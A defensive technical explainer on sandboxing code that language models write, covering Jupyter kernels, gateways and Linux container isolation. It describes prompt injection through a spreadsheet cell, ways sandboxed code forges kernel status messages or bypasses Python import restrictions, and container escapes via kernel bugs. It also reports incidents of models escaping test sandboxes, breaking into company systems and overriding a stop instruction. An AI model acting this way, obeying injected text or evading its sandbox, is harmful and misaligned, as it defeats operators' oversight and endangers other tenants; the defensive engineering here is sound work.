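# Sandboxing AI-generated code with gVisor, Kubernetes and Jupyter

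## What a hosted code interpreter does and what can go wrong

A code interpreter runs the code a language model writes and returns the output to the model. A language model alone can only produce text, but with a code interpreter it can add up a column of 50,000 figures, draw a chart or convert a file. A hosted code interpreter runs on the provider's computers, so the user installs nothing. The provider therefore runs code that no person has read, on behalf of anyone with an account. It runs each session's code in a separate sandbox, which is a confined environment.

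### The loop

An application sends the model a question and a list of tools. If code would help, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured block that names the tool and contains the code. The service runs the code in the sandbox and adds whatever the program printed to the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes more. In Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the result includes the program's normal output, its error messages and a return code, which is zero if the command succeeded.

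*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as a short algorithm. At turn *t* the model generates a tool call *a<sub>t</sub>* from the user's prompt and the history so far. The service executes *a<sub>t</sub>* in the sandbox, obtains an observation *obs<sub>t</sub>*, and appends the pair (*a<sub>t</sub>*, *obs<sub>t</sub>*) to the history. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or the turn limit is reached. Errors count as observations too. One use listed in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* is letting the model rewrite and rerun failing code until it works. In one chemistry task from Cheng and colleagues, the first package the model installed would not import. By turn 8 the model was installing Java, and by turn 18 it was running a different program, with no person approving any step.

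The model normally runs outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this arrangement for the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of AI agents, in which the controlling software runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. Taking over such a sandbox does not in itself give code access to the model, but it does let the code control the text sent back to the model. The sandbox also lasts beyond a single call, so a file left by one call may still be there for the next. OpenAI discards a session's environment after 20 minutes without use, while Anthropic lets a customer return to one for up to 30 days.

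### Three lines of code and the layers beneath them

Suppose a user uploads a file called sales.csv and asks whether public holidays explain the dips in it. The model issues this:

```
data = pandas.read_csv("sales.csv")
!pip install statsforecast
page = requests.get(holiday_calendar)
```

The first line reads the user's file. The exclamation mark in the second passes the rest of the line to a command shell, which downloads and installs a forecasting package. The third requests a web page. Whether the last two work depends on the provider. With Anthropic's tool they fail, because the sandbox has no internet access and the model can use only the libraries already installed. The sandbox that Cheng and colleagues built has internet access, and their models used it freely to install packages and query outside services.

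A process is a running program with its own memory. The Python interpreter is one, and `pip install` starts another. A kernel is the core program of an operating system, which manages memory, files, devices and processes. Despite its name, a Jupyter kernel is a process, the long-running interpreter that executes the model's Python code in many of these services. To open a file or a network connection, a process must make a request to the operating system's kernel, called a system call. The host is the physical or virtual machine whose Linux kernel the sandbox ultimately depends on.

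A container is a group of Linux processes that has a restricted view of the system, a limited share of its resources, and uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a whole computer imitated in software, with its own kernel. Kubernetes is a system for running containers across many machines. Each machine is called a node and is usually a virtual machine rented from a cloud company. The smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a node is a pod, which consists of one or more containers. Providers use these words loosely. OpenAI's documentation defines its "container" as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine", so a customer cannot tell from the label whether the code will use the host's kernel or a separate one.

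In a service built from Jupyter, gVisor and Kubernetes, the Jupyter kernel executes the three lines. It runs in a container, which determines the files and other processes it can see. When `read_csv` opens sales.csv, the system call goes first to gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the code and the host's kernel. The container is inside a pod, which Kubernetes created and will later delete. Network rules and any credentials the code can reach determine whether the second and third lines get an answer from outside, and under whose identity. The pod runs on a node, whose Linux kernel runs in a virtual machine on the cloud company's hardware.

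Other stacks omit or replace some layers. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for workloads of this kind, can run on either gVisor or Kata Containers, which gives each pod a small virtual machine. The British institute's toolkit offers plain Docker containers for getting started and full virtual machines for high-risk tests.

### Where harmful code comes from

The model may make a mistake, such as running a delete command on the wrong path or writing a loop that never ends. When the British institute released its toolkit, it named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main current concern. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a typical case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Testers told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to stop before the final submission of a web form, but it submitted the form several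 times because it expected one more confirmation page.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, during internal cybersecurity tests, got around the controls that cut them off from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked for these break-ins, and OpenAI calls the models' actions misaligned with the tasks it had set. The tests were about hacking and the models ran with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often a model will attack its surroundings while analysing a sales file. But because a model can attack systems without being asked to, a sandbox that protects only against accidents is too weak, even for a provider whose users are all honest.

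Some users deliberately ask for harmful code. Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, sent 1,260 prompts to seven OpenAI and Google models with hosted interpreters, asking for code that would exhaust processor time, memory or disk space. Refusals ranged from 0.5% of prompts for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini, and o4-mini ran the requested code successfully in 70.2% of cases. Newer models have replaced all seven, so these rates are out of date, but harmful requests are still hard to tell from legitimate ones. For example, one prompt asked for a million small data tables and a report of the memory they used, which could be a legitimate engineering test or an attempt at sabotage. A model that refused every such request would be useless for data analysis, so limiting memory works better than judging the user's motive.

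The remaining route, prompt injection, needs no account with the provider. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He wrote that a language model makes no distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. A programmer can tell a database to treat a piece of input strictly as data, but there is no equivalent for a language model, and David C thinks there may never be one.

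Hidden text can easily enter the model's context through this loop. If the model prints the first rows of sales.csv, every cell in those rows enters its context alongside the user's question, including a "notes" cell that a supplier filled in. The text of the holiday page also enters the context once the model prints it. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only needs to be able to place content somewhere the agent will look.

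Such text already appears on the web, but rarely. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to about 15,400 instances, about 70% of them in parts of the page that a browser never displays. Many were written by site owners trying to keep AI crawlers off their content. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarize these pages, compliance with the injected instructions peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to about 1% or less when the input kept the page's structure.

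The survey cites a far higher success rate of 50–80% for attacks on commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The two results are compatible because Khodayari and colleagues tested attacks already present on the web, 95% of them from 54 stock templates, on models that only summarised, while the higher figure comes from attacks on agents that take actions. A provider has to plan for attacks of the second kind, because the attacker chooses the wording.

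Once code reaches the sandbox, its origin no longer matters, because a command that deletes a directory has the same effect whether it came from a mistake, a malicious customer or a supplier's spreadsheet. Inspecting requests beforehand gives only limited protection. A filter that looks for dangerous code would miss a request that describes the malicious program in ordinary language. In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) tested both kinds of attack on two open-source code interpreters running six models, and found that ordinary-language descriptions succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for supplying the code itself.

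### What there is to protect

A code-interpreter service lets strangers run code of their choice, which an ordinary server must prevent. Ba and colleagues list three goals for an attacker: to run unauthorised code, to get past the sandbox's restrictions, and to leave something behind that keeps control. A malicious customer can achieve the first with almost no effort, so security depends on what the code can reach once it is running.

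The host comes first because whoever controls its kernel controls every sandbox on the machine. Next are the other tenants, customers whose files and programs share the provider's hardware. Cloud credentials are the keys and tokens the provider's machines use to authenticate to other services. A stolen key can work from anywhere, even after the sandbox is gone, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps model credentials out of the environment its test agents can access. Internal networks also need protection because databases and administration pages often accept any request from inside the network.

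A sandbox can't isolate the code from the user's own files, such as sales.csv, because the code needs them to be useful. Customers also share computing time, so one customer's endless loop can slow down other customers' code or increase the provider's bill. Anthropic allows each sandbox one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk. OpenAI sells memory in tiers from 1 to 64 GB.

A single incident can involve several of these problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and gained full administrative control of at least one. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's own security monitoring. They also identified a known vulnerability in a Linux machine underneath their test environment.

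### Three questions inside "is it sandboxed?"

Nearly every provider will answer yes to that question, but "yes" can mean that the code cannot reach the host, that it cannot reach other tenants, or that it can do little harm with the access it already has.

Code that breaks into the host can usually reach the other tenants on it. Code can also reach another tenant's data without compromising the host's kernel, through shared storage, a network route between two pods, or a recycled sandbox that still holds the last customer's files. The British institute classifies isolation along three axes: the tools a model may use, the host and the network. It has no separate axis for tenants, which makes sense for an evaluator running its own tests, but a public service has to add one.

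Code can do harm through the access it already has, without escaping the sandbox. Suppose the "notes" cell in sales.csv contains an instruction to send the whole file to an outside address, and the model adds a line of Python that does so. The process reads only a file it is meant to see, gVisor handles every system call correctly, and the host is never in danger, but the data still leaves if the network rules allow the connection. David C's rule for estimating the damage is to imagine handing the attacker the model's tools directly. For a code interpreter, that means listing the files in the sandbox, the addresses it can contact, the credentials it can read and the hours it can run.

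Three cases that came to light in July and August 2026 show how different these questions are. OpenAI's models broke out through a previously unknown software flaw. The Claude models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reached real companies' systems over an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open. In a test at the British institute, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also discusses, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online with internet access the testers had deliberately given it. Stronger sandbox isolation would have helped only in the first case. Anthropic then reviewed recent internal tests run in its own sandboxes and found no escapes, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used.

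Cutting off the internet, as Anthropic does for its hosted tool, removes much of the danger from existing access, but it also stops the second and third lines of the example from working. It does not make the first line safer. Code that can read sales.csv can also read it incorrectly, alter the working copy or print a false total, which the model will pass on to the user.

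## How a Jupyter kernel runs the model's Python and shell commands

The Jupyter kernel is the innermost layer, the process that executes `data = pandas.read_csv("sales.csv")`. Jupyter is an open-source project known mainly for notebooks, documents in which a person types code and sees the output underneath. A client displays the notebook, and a Jupyter kernel runs the code. The two communicate only through messages, so a provider can replace the client with its own software and send the model's code to the same kind of Jupyter kernel. The usual Jupyter kernel for Python is IPython, and the details about Python below refer to it.

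### Channels, keys and signatures

The client and the Jupyter kernel exchange messages through ZeroMQ, a library for passing data between processes. Jupyter's protocol specification gives each kernel five channels, each with its own network port.

| Channel | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Shell | Requests to run code, and the replies |
| IOPub | Output, errors and status changes, sent to every connected client |
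| Control | Requests to interrupt, shut down or debug |
| Stdin | Requests from running code for typed input, and the answers |
| Heartbeat | Short strings of bytes that the Jupyter kernel echoes back |

Shell requests wait in a queue, so a shutdown request on that channel would wait behind the loop the client wants to stop. The client sends it on the control channel instead. A Jupyter kernel stuck in an endless loop can keep echoing the heartbeat, so the heartbeat shows only that the process is alive. The stdin channel is meant for a person typing at a keyboard. If the model's code calls Python's `input()`, the kernel may wait indefinitely for an answer. If the client has set `allow_stdin` to false in its request, the call should fail at once.

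A Jupyter kernel receives a connection file at startup. According to Jupyter's guide for kernel developers, the file contains a network address, five random port numbers and a secret key, and only the current user can open it. In version 5.6 of the protocol, the kernel can choose its own ports and report them back, but the connection file still contains the key.

The key prevents other users of the same machine from sending code to the Jupyter kernel. Every message has four main parts: a header with an identifier and a message type, a copy of the header of the message that caused this one, metadata, and the content. The sender computes a signature from all four:

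signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, header ‖ parent header ‖ metadata ‖ content)

Here ‖ means joining the parts end to end, and HMAC is a checksum that depends on a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result differs. A sender without the key can't produce a valid signature or change the content of a signed message unnoticed. The signature doesn't cover binary attachments, which some interactive widgets use but the standard messages don't.

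Signing messages doesn't hide their contents. Jupyter's *Transport security for kernels* warns that the channels are unencrypted by default, so any process on the machine that can reach the ports can read all the output. Version 8.9 of Jupyter's client library added optional encryption, which stores its keys in the same connection file.

### One request and its replies

Suppose the model's first call loads the sales file, prints a word and ends with an expression that counts the rows. The exchange looks like this, with invented values and most fields left out:

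```
shell   execute_request   id: a1
          code:  import pandas
                 data = pandas.read_csv("sales.csv")
                 print("loaded")
                 len(data)
          allow_stdin: false

iopub   status            parent: a1   state: busy
iopub   execute_input     parent: a1   count: 1, code: (as above)
iopub   stream            parent: a1   stdout: "loaded"
iopub   execute_result    parent: a1   text/plain: "730"
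shell   execute_reply     parent: a1   status: ok, count: 1
iopub   status            parent: a1   state: idle
```

The `execute_input` message repeats the code to every connected client, so people working together can see what is running. A `stream` message carries printed text, and a long program sends many of them. The value of the last expression arrives separately, in `execute_result`. A `display_data` message can carry a chart in several versions, such as an image and a text description, for the client to choose from.

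If sales.csv were missing, the Jupyter kernel would send an `error` message with the error's name, an explanation and the traceback (the chain of function calls that led to the failure). The reply's status would also be `error`.

A client uses the parent identifier to match each output to its request. It also has to wait for the `idle` message, which marks the end of the output, because the reply travels on a different channel and can arrive before the last printed line.

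Shemyakov's *Setting Up a Secure Python Sandbox for LLM Agents* gives a small working example that runs a web server and a Jupyter kernel in one gVisor pod. The server returns the first `stream` message it receives and then shuts the Jupyter kernel down, without waiting for the program to finish. If a program printed "loaded" and then spent a minute fitting a forecast, the server would return only "loaded", and the shutdown would cut off the forecast.

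### Why variables survive between calls

The Jupyter kernel is a single process that stays alive between calls, so the table `data` remains in its memory. If the model runs `data["total"].mean()` two minutes later, Python doesn't need to read the file again. Shemyakov's server starts a new kernel for every request, so this second call would fail there because `data` would no longer exist. The post lists session management among the things to add before production use.

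When the kernel process ends because of a crash, a restart or the container's memory limit, its variables are lost, but files on disk remain. Every message header includes a session identifier, and a restarted Jupyter kernel should use a new one so that the client can detect the restart. The service should then add a notice to the model's context, because otherwise the model will write code that depends on the lost variables.

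Harmful changes persist too. Suppose an instruction hidden in the "notes" column leads the model to run code that replaces `pandas.read_csv` with a version that drops every row from one supplier. Each later call in the session will load incomplete data without any error. Restarting the Jupyter kernel removes the altered function from memory but doesn't repair a pandas file that the code changed on disk, so only a new sandbox guarantees a clean start.

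### Interrupts and time limits

A request to run code has no field for a time limit, so the client has to time the code itself. Jupyter's *nbclient package* describes a client library that runs whole notebooks unattended. When a piece of code exceeds its limit, the library either raises an error and stops, or interrupts the code and moves on to the next piece. An operator can also supply a function that sets the limit based on the code, for example allowing more time to train a model than to add up a column. Code keeps using the processor after the client stops waiting for the answer, so the client also has to stop the code.

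Jupyter normally interrupts running code with SIGINT, the operating-system signal that Ctrl-C sends in a terminal. Python turns it into a KeyboardInterrupt exception, which stops the code and leaves its variables intact. Jupyter's client library can send signals to the Jupyter kernel's whole process group, which usually includes programs the code has started, such as pip. For languages that can't catch the signal, the client can send an `interrupt_request` message on the control channel instead.

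Code can keep running after an interrupt even if it isn't malicious. Models sometimes write a bare `except:`, which catches every Python exception, including `KeyboardInterrupt`. A loop that uses one to retry a failed download will catch the interrupt and go on to its next attempt. A long calculation in a compiled library may not respond to the interrupt until it finishes.

To shut down a kernel, Jupyter's library sends SIGINT and then a shutdown message. If the kernel is still running halfway through a set waiting time, the library sends SIGTERM, and finally SIGKILL, which a process can't catch or ignore. But a Linux program can leave its process group with a single system call, and can then miss even SIGKILL. To enforce a deadline, the provider must therefore be able to end the whole container or pod from outside.

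### How bash commands run

When IPython runs `!pip install statsforecast`, the shell and pip run as child processes of the Jupyter kernel, under the same account and in the same container. They inherit the kernel's working directory and environment variables, which are named settings that a process passes to the programs it starts. Disabling the exclamation mark adds no security, because Python code can start the same programs through the standard `subprocess` module.

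IPython runs each `!` command in a new shell, which exits when the command finishes. If the model writes `!cd reports` and then `!ls`, the second command still lists the original directory. A model can easily get this wrong, because in an ordinary terminal `cd` affects later commands. IPython's own `%cd` command changes the Jupyter kernel's working directory, which later shell commands inherit.

A provider can instead install a separate command server in the container, a small program that accepts a command, runs it in bash and returns the output and return code. It can work while the Jupyter kernel is busy or after it has crashed. If the server keeps one bash process open, the current directory and shell variables also persist between commands. However, bash and the kernel do not share memory, so Python has to save the table called `data` to a file before bash can use it. The command server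 also needs its own time limits, and it has to stop every process that a command leaves running.

The choice between the two designs matters little for security because both run commands inside the same container. If the command server runs under the same account as the commands, a command can kill it. Running the server under a separate account prevents this, but the server still returns whatever text the command printed.

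### A server inside the sandbox or a gateway outside it

A provider's application usually runs on a different machine from the sandbox, and five ZeroMQ ports are awkward to expose over a network. Two Jupyter web servers, Kernel Gateway and Enterprise Gateway, solve this. According to Jupyter, an application using Kernel Gateway starts and stops kernels with ordinary web requests and sends code over a WebSocket, a web connection that stays open for messages in both directions. Jupyter's *WebSocket kernel wire protocols* explains how a Jupyter server combines all the channels into one WebSocket by labelling each message with its channel.

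Kernel Gateway starts Jupyter kernels on its own machine and file system, so if the kernel is in the sandbox, the gateway is too, and a provider runs one copy of the gateway per sandbox. Jupyter's *Features* page for Kernel Gateway lists an access token that clients must present and a cap on the number of kernels. Setting the cap to one forces every new session into a new container. Shemyakov's example has the same layout but uses a custom web server instead of Kernel Gateway.

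This arrangement is simple because one container image holds everything and only one port has to be open. But code running under the server's account can stop the server, answer requests in its place or read its token. A provider should therefore give each sandbox its own token that grants access to nothing else.

Enterprise Gateway runs outside the sandbox and places each Jupyter kernel elsewhere in the cluster. As Jupyter's *System Architecture* explains, the gateway first runs a script that creates a pod. Inside the pod, a launcher program creates the connection file and five ports, encrypts the connection details so that only the gateway can read them, and sends them back. The gateway then connects to the ports. Because the gateway cannot send an operating-system signal to a process on another machine, the launcher also listens for interrupt and shutdown requests and carries them out.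 Code in the pod may be able to kill the launcher, and the gateway then has to delete the pod instead.

Jupyter's *Kubernetes deployments* describes the default settings. Each Jupyter kernel gets its own pod and namespace, a named division of the cluster with separate permissions. The Jupyter kernel runs under an ordinary account, and the gateway refuses requests to run it as root, the Linux administrator account. The gateway also removes Jupyter kernels that have been unused for an hour.

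Other defaults are less safe for code that nobody has read. The pod template puts the gateway's address in an environment variable, which the code can read, and the gateway requires no access token unless the operator sets one. If the network rules also allow the connection, code in one sandbox can send the gateway the same requests as the provider's application, and may reach other users' Jupyter kernels. The template also doesn't select gVisor. To use it, the operator has to add the `runtimeClassName` setting, which tells Kubernetes what software should start the pod. Shemyakov's example sets it to `gvisor`.

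A gateway outside the sandbox needs more privileges than one inside it. Enterprise Gateway must be able to create namespaces, pods and permissions across the cluster, so an attacker who took it over could affect every tenant. But a public service needs some controller that the sandboxed code can't kill, at least to enforce deadlines. A reasonable compromise is to run a simple server inside each sandbox to handle Jupyter's messages, and a separate controller outside the sandboxes. The controller creates and deletes sandboxes and accepts only short, plain responses from them.

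### Why restrictions inside Python fail

The Jupyter kernel runs code with all the rights of its own operating-system account. If that account can read a file, so can the model's code. Jupyter's protocol keeps the user's variables separate from the Jupyter kernel's internal ones, but this only prevents accidental name clashes. Because the Jupyter kernel runs as a separate process, a crash in the model's code doesn't crash the client. Jupyter provides no other isolation. The limited permissions in Shemyakov's example come from the container, which starts everything under an ordinary account.

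It is tempting to add restrictions in Python itself, for example by blocking `import os`, the statement that gives access to files and programs. But pandas has already imported `os` for its own use. Once the first line of the example has run, this line starts a shell command without importing anything:

```
pandas.io.common.os.system("ls /")
```

Blocking that route leaves many others open. Every Python object links to its class, and every class inherits from `object`, which a program can use to list the classes loaded in the process. Some of these classes give access to functions that open files or start programs. A filter that searches the code for `os.system` will miss a program that assembles the name from pieces while it runs. The standard `ctypes` module can call functions in compiled libraries directly, bypassing any Python function that the provider has replaced. To close all these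 routes, a provider would have to remove pandas and most other libraries that make a code interpreter useful.

In Shemyakov's example, such a restriction is easy to bypass. The server has one web address for installing packages, which accepts only numpy, pandas, matplotlib and scikit-learn, and another for running code, which accepts any code, including `!pip install statsforecast`. Only a network rule could block that download, although the post lists limited imports among the security features.

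The code can reach files, other programs and the network only through system calls, no matter which Python features it uses, so restrictions have to apply to those calls, outside the interpreter.

### Treating everything from the sandbox as untrusted

Message signatures can't distinguish genuine output from false output, because a valid signature shows only that the sender had access to the key, and the model's code has that access. The key is in the connection file, which is readable by the account that runs both the Jupyter kernel and the code. IPython's `%connect_info` command displays the connection details, and Jupyter's *Connecting to an existing IPython kernel using the Qt Console* recommends it for attaching a second client. A restart normally reuses the same connection file, so a stolen key continues to work. The code can also forge messages without stealing the key, because it runs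 in the process that signs them and can call the same functions to send a signed message with any content.

Status messages are unreliable. Code can send `idle` while a background process is still running, or report `ok` after a failure. It can also replace the IPython function that displays errors, as students have done to hide failed tests in automatically marked notebooks. In some cases this stalled the Jupyter kernel, and a client without a time limit would have waited forever. Background threads can also send output after `idle`, even when the code isn't malicious. A provider should measure running time and processor use from outside the sandbox, and never base a bill or a security decision on a status message.

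File names need the same caution. If the code names a chart `../../settings/config.json`, a service that adds this name to the path of its download folder could overwrite one of its own files, because two dots mean the directory above. A file called `chart.png` may also be a symbolic link, which is a pointer to another file. If the service follows the link on its own machine, it may send the customer one of the provider's private files. The service can avoid both problems by choosing its own names for the copies and refusing links.

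Jupyter messages can contain HTML. If the provider's website inserts that HTML into its own page, any script in it runs in the user's browser with access to the user's account. The website can avoid this by showing only images and plain text, or by displaying the HTML in an isolated frame. A service should also ignore some older message fields that can make a client open a file for editing or fill in the next piece of code. Jupyter also allows messages in pickle, a Python data format, instead of the usual JSON. Reading a pickle can run code chosen by its sender, so a client outside the sandbox should accept only JSON. The client should also limit the total size of the output, because a loop that prints forever will otherwise fill its memory.

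Plain text output can still carry a prompt injection. The service has to pass the output to the model, but it can mark it as tool output and limit what the model can do next.

Each customer needs a separate Jupyter kernel. Two customers using the same kernel would share every variable, and the IOPub channel would send each customer's code and output to the other. The `username` field in the message header offers no protection, since the sender fills it in. Newer versions of the protocol let a kernel run several requests at once in subshells, but these are threads in one process and share its memory.

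Giving each customer a separate Jupyter kernel in the same container is also unsafe, so each customer needs a separate sandbox. If the kernels run under the same user account, either customer's code can read the other's connection file and send commands to the other's kernel. Separate accounts protect the files, but one customer's code could still read the other's output through the unencrypted ports.

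## What an ordinary Linux container isolates

A container runtime creates a Linux container by combining several separate kernel features that restrict processes. The standard low-level runtime is runc, which both Docker and containerd use. Containerd manages the containers on many Kubernetes nodes. For each sandbox, runc receives a configuration file and a directory holding the unpacked container image. It sets up the restrictions, starts the first program under them (here, the Jupyter kernel), and exits. Every process the Jupyter kernel starts later, including the shell and pip, inherits the same restrictions.

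### Namespaces: what the code can see

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that the whole machine would otherwise share. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) lists eight types. These four make the most visible difference to the sales example:

| Namespace | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | `read_csv` finds sales.csv in a file tree made up of the image and the user's uploads | The code can open files anywhere on the node if their permissions allow it |
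| Process ID | The code sees only its own processes, numbered from 1 | The code can list every process on the node and kill those under the same account number |
| Network | The Jupyter kernel's five ports are on a private internal address | Other sandboxes on the node can try to connect to those ports |
| IPC | The code has its own shared memory | The code may be able to open shared memory that belongs to another sandbox |

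Three other namespaces isolate the hostname, the view of control groups and the clocks that count time since boot. The eighth, the user namespace, concerns privileges and is discussed below.

A new network namespace has no connection to anything outside it. Docker and Kubernetes normally add a connection, so the request for the holiday page succeeds unless a separate network rule blocks it.

Some parts of the kernel have no namespace. Docker's documentation gives two examples, the system date and time and the keyring that stores passwords and encryption keys. If code in one sandbox could set the date, the date would change for every customer on the node, so the runtime has to forbid that operation by means other than namespaces.

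### Cgroups: how much the code can use

Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use, and how many processes it can contain. Suppose the model writes a faulty join, and pandas starts building a table with several billion rows. If the sandbox has a memory limit, the Linux kernel kills a process inside the sandbox when the sandbox reaches that limit. That process is usually the Jupyter kernel, because it uses the most memory. The user loses the session's variables, but nobody else notices. Without a limit, the whole node runs out of memory, and the Linux kernel may kill another customer's process.

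The model often gets no Python error in either case. Linux usually lets a program reserve more memory than is available and supplies that memory only when the program writes to it, so the process is killed partway through the calculation. Unless the service reports that memory ran out, the model may run the same join again.

A processor limit slows the code down instead of stopping it. The kernel typically counts processor time in periods of 100 milliseconds. A sandbox limited to one processor can use 100 milliseconds of processor time per period, so code running on four processors at once uses up its share in 25 milliseconds and waits for the other 75. An endless loop therefore slows down only its own session. Without a limit, a program with enough threads can take most of the node's processor time.

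The third danger is a program that keeps starting copies of itself. Once the sandbox reaches its process limit, no new process can start in it. The sandbox may become useless, since even a command server inside it can't start a shell, but the provider can still delete it from outside. Without a limit, the copies can fill the node's process table, and then nobody, including an administrator trying to fix the problem, can start a program on the node.

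*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a sample configuration for running AI-generated code on Kubernetes, with limits of one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space. Kubernetes itself enforces the disk limit, because cgroups can limit how fast a process reads and writes but not how much space its files take up. The sample doesn't limit the number of processes. Kubernetes takes that limit from each node's settings, so an operator who copies the sample also has to check those settings.

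### Capabilities and user namespaces: which privileges the code holds

Linux divides the powers of root into about 40 capabilities. For example, CAP_NET_ADMIN lets a process change network settings, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN lets it mount file systems, among many other things. By default, Docker gives a root process in a container 14 of these capabilities. The process can install system packages and overwrite the pandas files in its own container, but it can't mount the node's disk to read it.

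Podala Narasimha's sample goes further by running the code under an ordinary account, removing every capability and making the image's files read-only. `pip install statsforecast` then needs a separate writable directory, and the model can't install system packages. This hinders a model that solves problems by installing software, as the one in Cheng and colleagues' chemistry task did when it installed Java.

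Removing capabilities also prevents processes in a container from exploiting some kernel bugs. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes a bug in networking code originally written for IBM mainframes, which an AI system from the security company XBOW found in 2026. A process with CAP_NET_ADMIN can use the bug to gain full root privileges. An ordinary container doesn't have that capability, but many containers with extra privileges do.

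A user namespace maps account numbers inside the container to different ones on the host. Root inside the container can be account 100,000 on the host, where it has no special rights, so code that escapes the container has very little power there. Kubernetes doesn't create a user namespace unless the pod's configuration requests it. *Hardening Kubernetes with seccomp*, by devopstales, shows a test on Kubernetes 1.22, a version from 2021, in which a container had its own process namespace but no user namespace. Root in that container was also root on the node, restricted only by the other isolation features.

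User namespaces also carry a risk, because a process that creates one receives every capability inside it and can then call kernel code it normally couldn't, such as the code that configures the firewall. A provider should therefore put the container in a user namespace and prevent the model's code from creating another. In Docker, the system-call filter blocks the creation of new user namespaces. Removing capabilities wouldn't block it, because on many systems Linux lets any process create a user namespace, even one with no capabilities.

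### Seccomp: which system calls the code can make

Seccomp attaches a small filter program to a process, and the kernel runs the filter at every system call. The filter can allow the call, refuse it or pass it to another program, an option gVisor can use. Docker's default filter allows only listed calls and returns a permission error for all others. According to Docker's documentation, the filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls.

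This filter allows all three lines in the sales example, because opening a file, starting pip and connecting to a web server use permitted calls. It blocks code from restarting the machine, loading a kernel module or replacing the kernel, but the container also lacks the capabilities these actions need. The filter matters more for calls that don't need a capability, such as those for io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data. Docker blocks io_uring because attackers could use its bugs to break out of containers.

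An ordinary Kubernetes pod may have no seccomp filter. Kubernetes (2021) acknowledged that its default setting, "Unconfined", made it more likely that programs would run without seccomp. *KEP-2413* describes how to make the runtime's own filter the default, but this takes effect only on nodes where the operator has switched it on. Kubernetes also warns that the filters differ between runtimes and versions. A provider should select a filter in every pod's configuration and test what it blocks.

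### Why one kernel bug can affect every container

When the filter allows a system call, the host kernel executes it with the same code, and often the same data, that it uses for every other container on the node. gVisor's introduction to its security design describes a program confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". A kernel bug can let the program take control of the kernel, which also enforces the namespaces, cgroups, capabilities and filters.

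A bug called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) showed this in April 2026. It was in the kernel's encryption code and involved the page cache, where the kernel keeps the contents of recently used files in memory. As Docker (2026) explains, the bug let an ordinary process alter the cached contents of any file it could read, even without write permission. Every program that later opened the file received the altered version.

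The page cache has no namespace. Xint, whose AI tool helped a researcher at the security firm Theori find the bug, showed that code in an unprivileged container could use the bug to become root on the host. Even without becoming root, one customer's code could have changed the pandas library that another customer's session was about to load, because sandboxes that start from the same image usually share one cached copy of each file in it.

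All four features had worked as designed. The page cache was outside the namespaces, the attack needed no unusual amount of memory or processor time and no capability, and Docker's default filter allowed the type of socket it used. The bug affected kernels going back to 2017. Details became public before many Linux distributions had a fix ready, so for several days many operators could only try to block access to the faulty code.

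Another bug, CVE-2026-23111, was in nf_tables, the kernel's firewall code. Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* traces it to a misplaced exclamation mark that reversed a condition. The bug let an unprivileged local user become root and escape a container. Developers fixed it on 5 February 2026, and a security company published a working attack on 8 June. Operators had four months to update, but a kernel update normally requires restarting the node, which ends every session on it. Some machines go much longer without an update. iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in June 2026 of active attacks using CVE-2022-0492, a four-year-old flaw in the cgroup code.

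Cybernews reports that 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities were published between January and late September 2026. That count overstates the risk, because the kernel's developers now assign a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security, and many of the bugs are in drivers or features that a container can't use. But an attacker needs only one that works, and Copy Fail alone is reason enough for a service that runs strangers' code not to rely on an ordinary container as the only barrier between customers.

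### Why a tighter filter is not enough

If a program never changes, an operator can record every system call it makes during testing and block the rest. But a code interpreter has no fixed program to record, because one session might add up a column, the next might compile a package from source, and another might start a web browser to turn a report into a PDF. According to gVisor's introduction, a filter meant to suit most programs has to leave most of the kernel exposed.

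A seccomp filter also gets little information about each system call. It receives the call's number and argument values, but text such as a file name is stored in the program's memory, and the filter receives only the address. It therefore can't allow the code to open sales.csv while refusing every other file. Some calls, such as `ioctl`, cover hundreds of unrelated operations, and libraries need a few of these.

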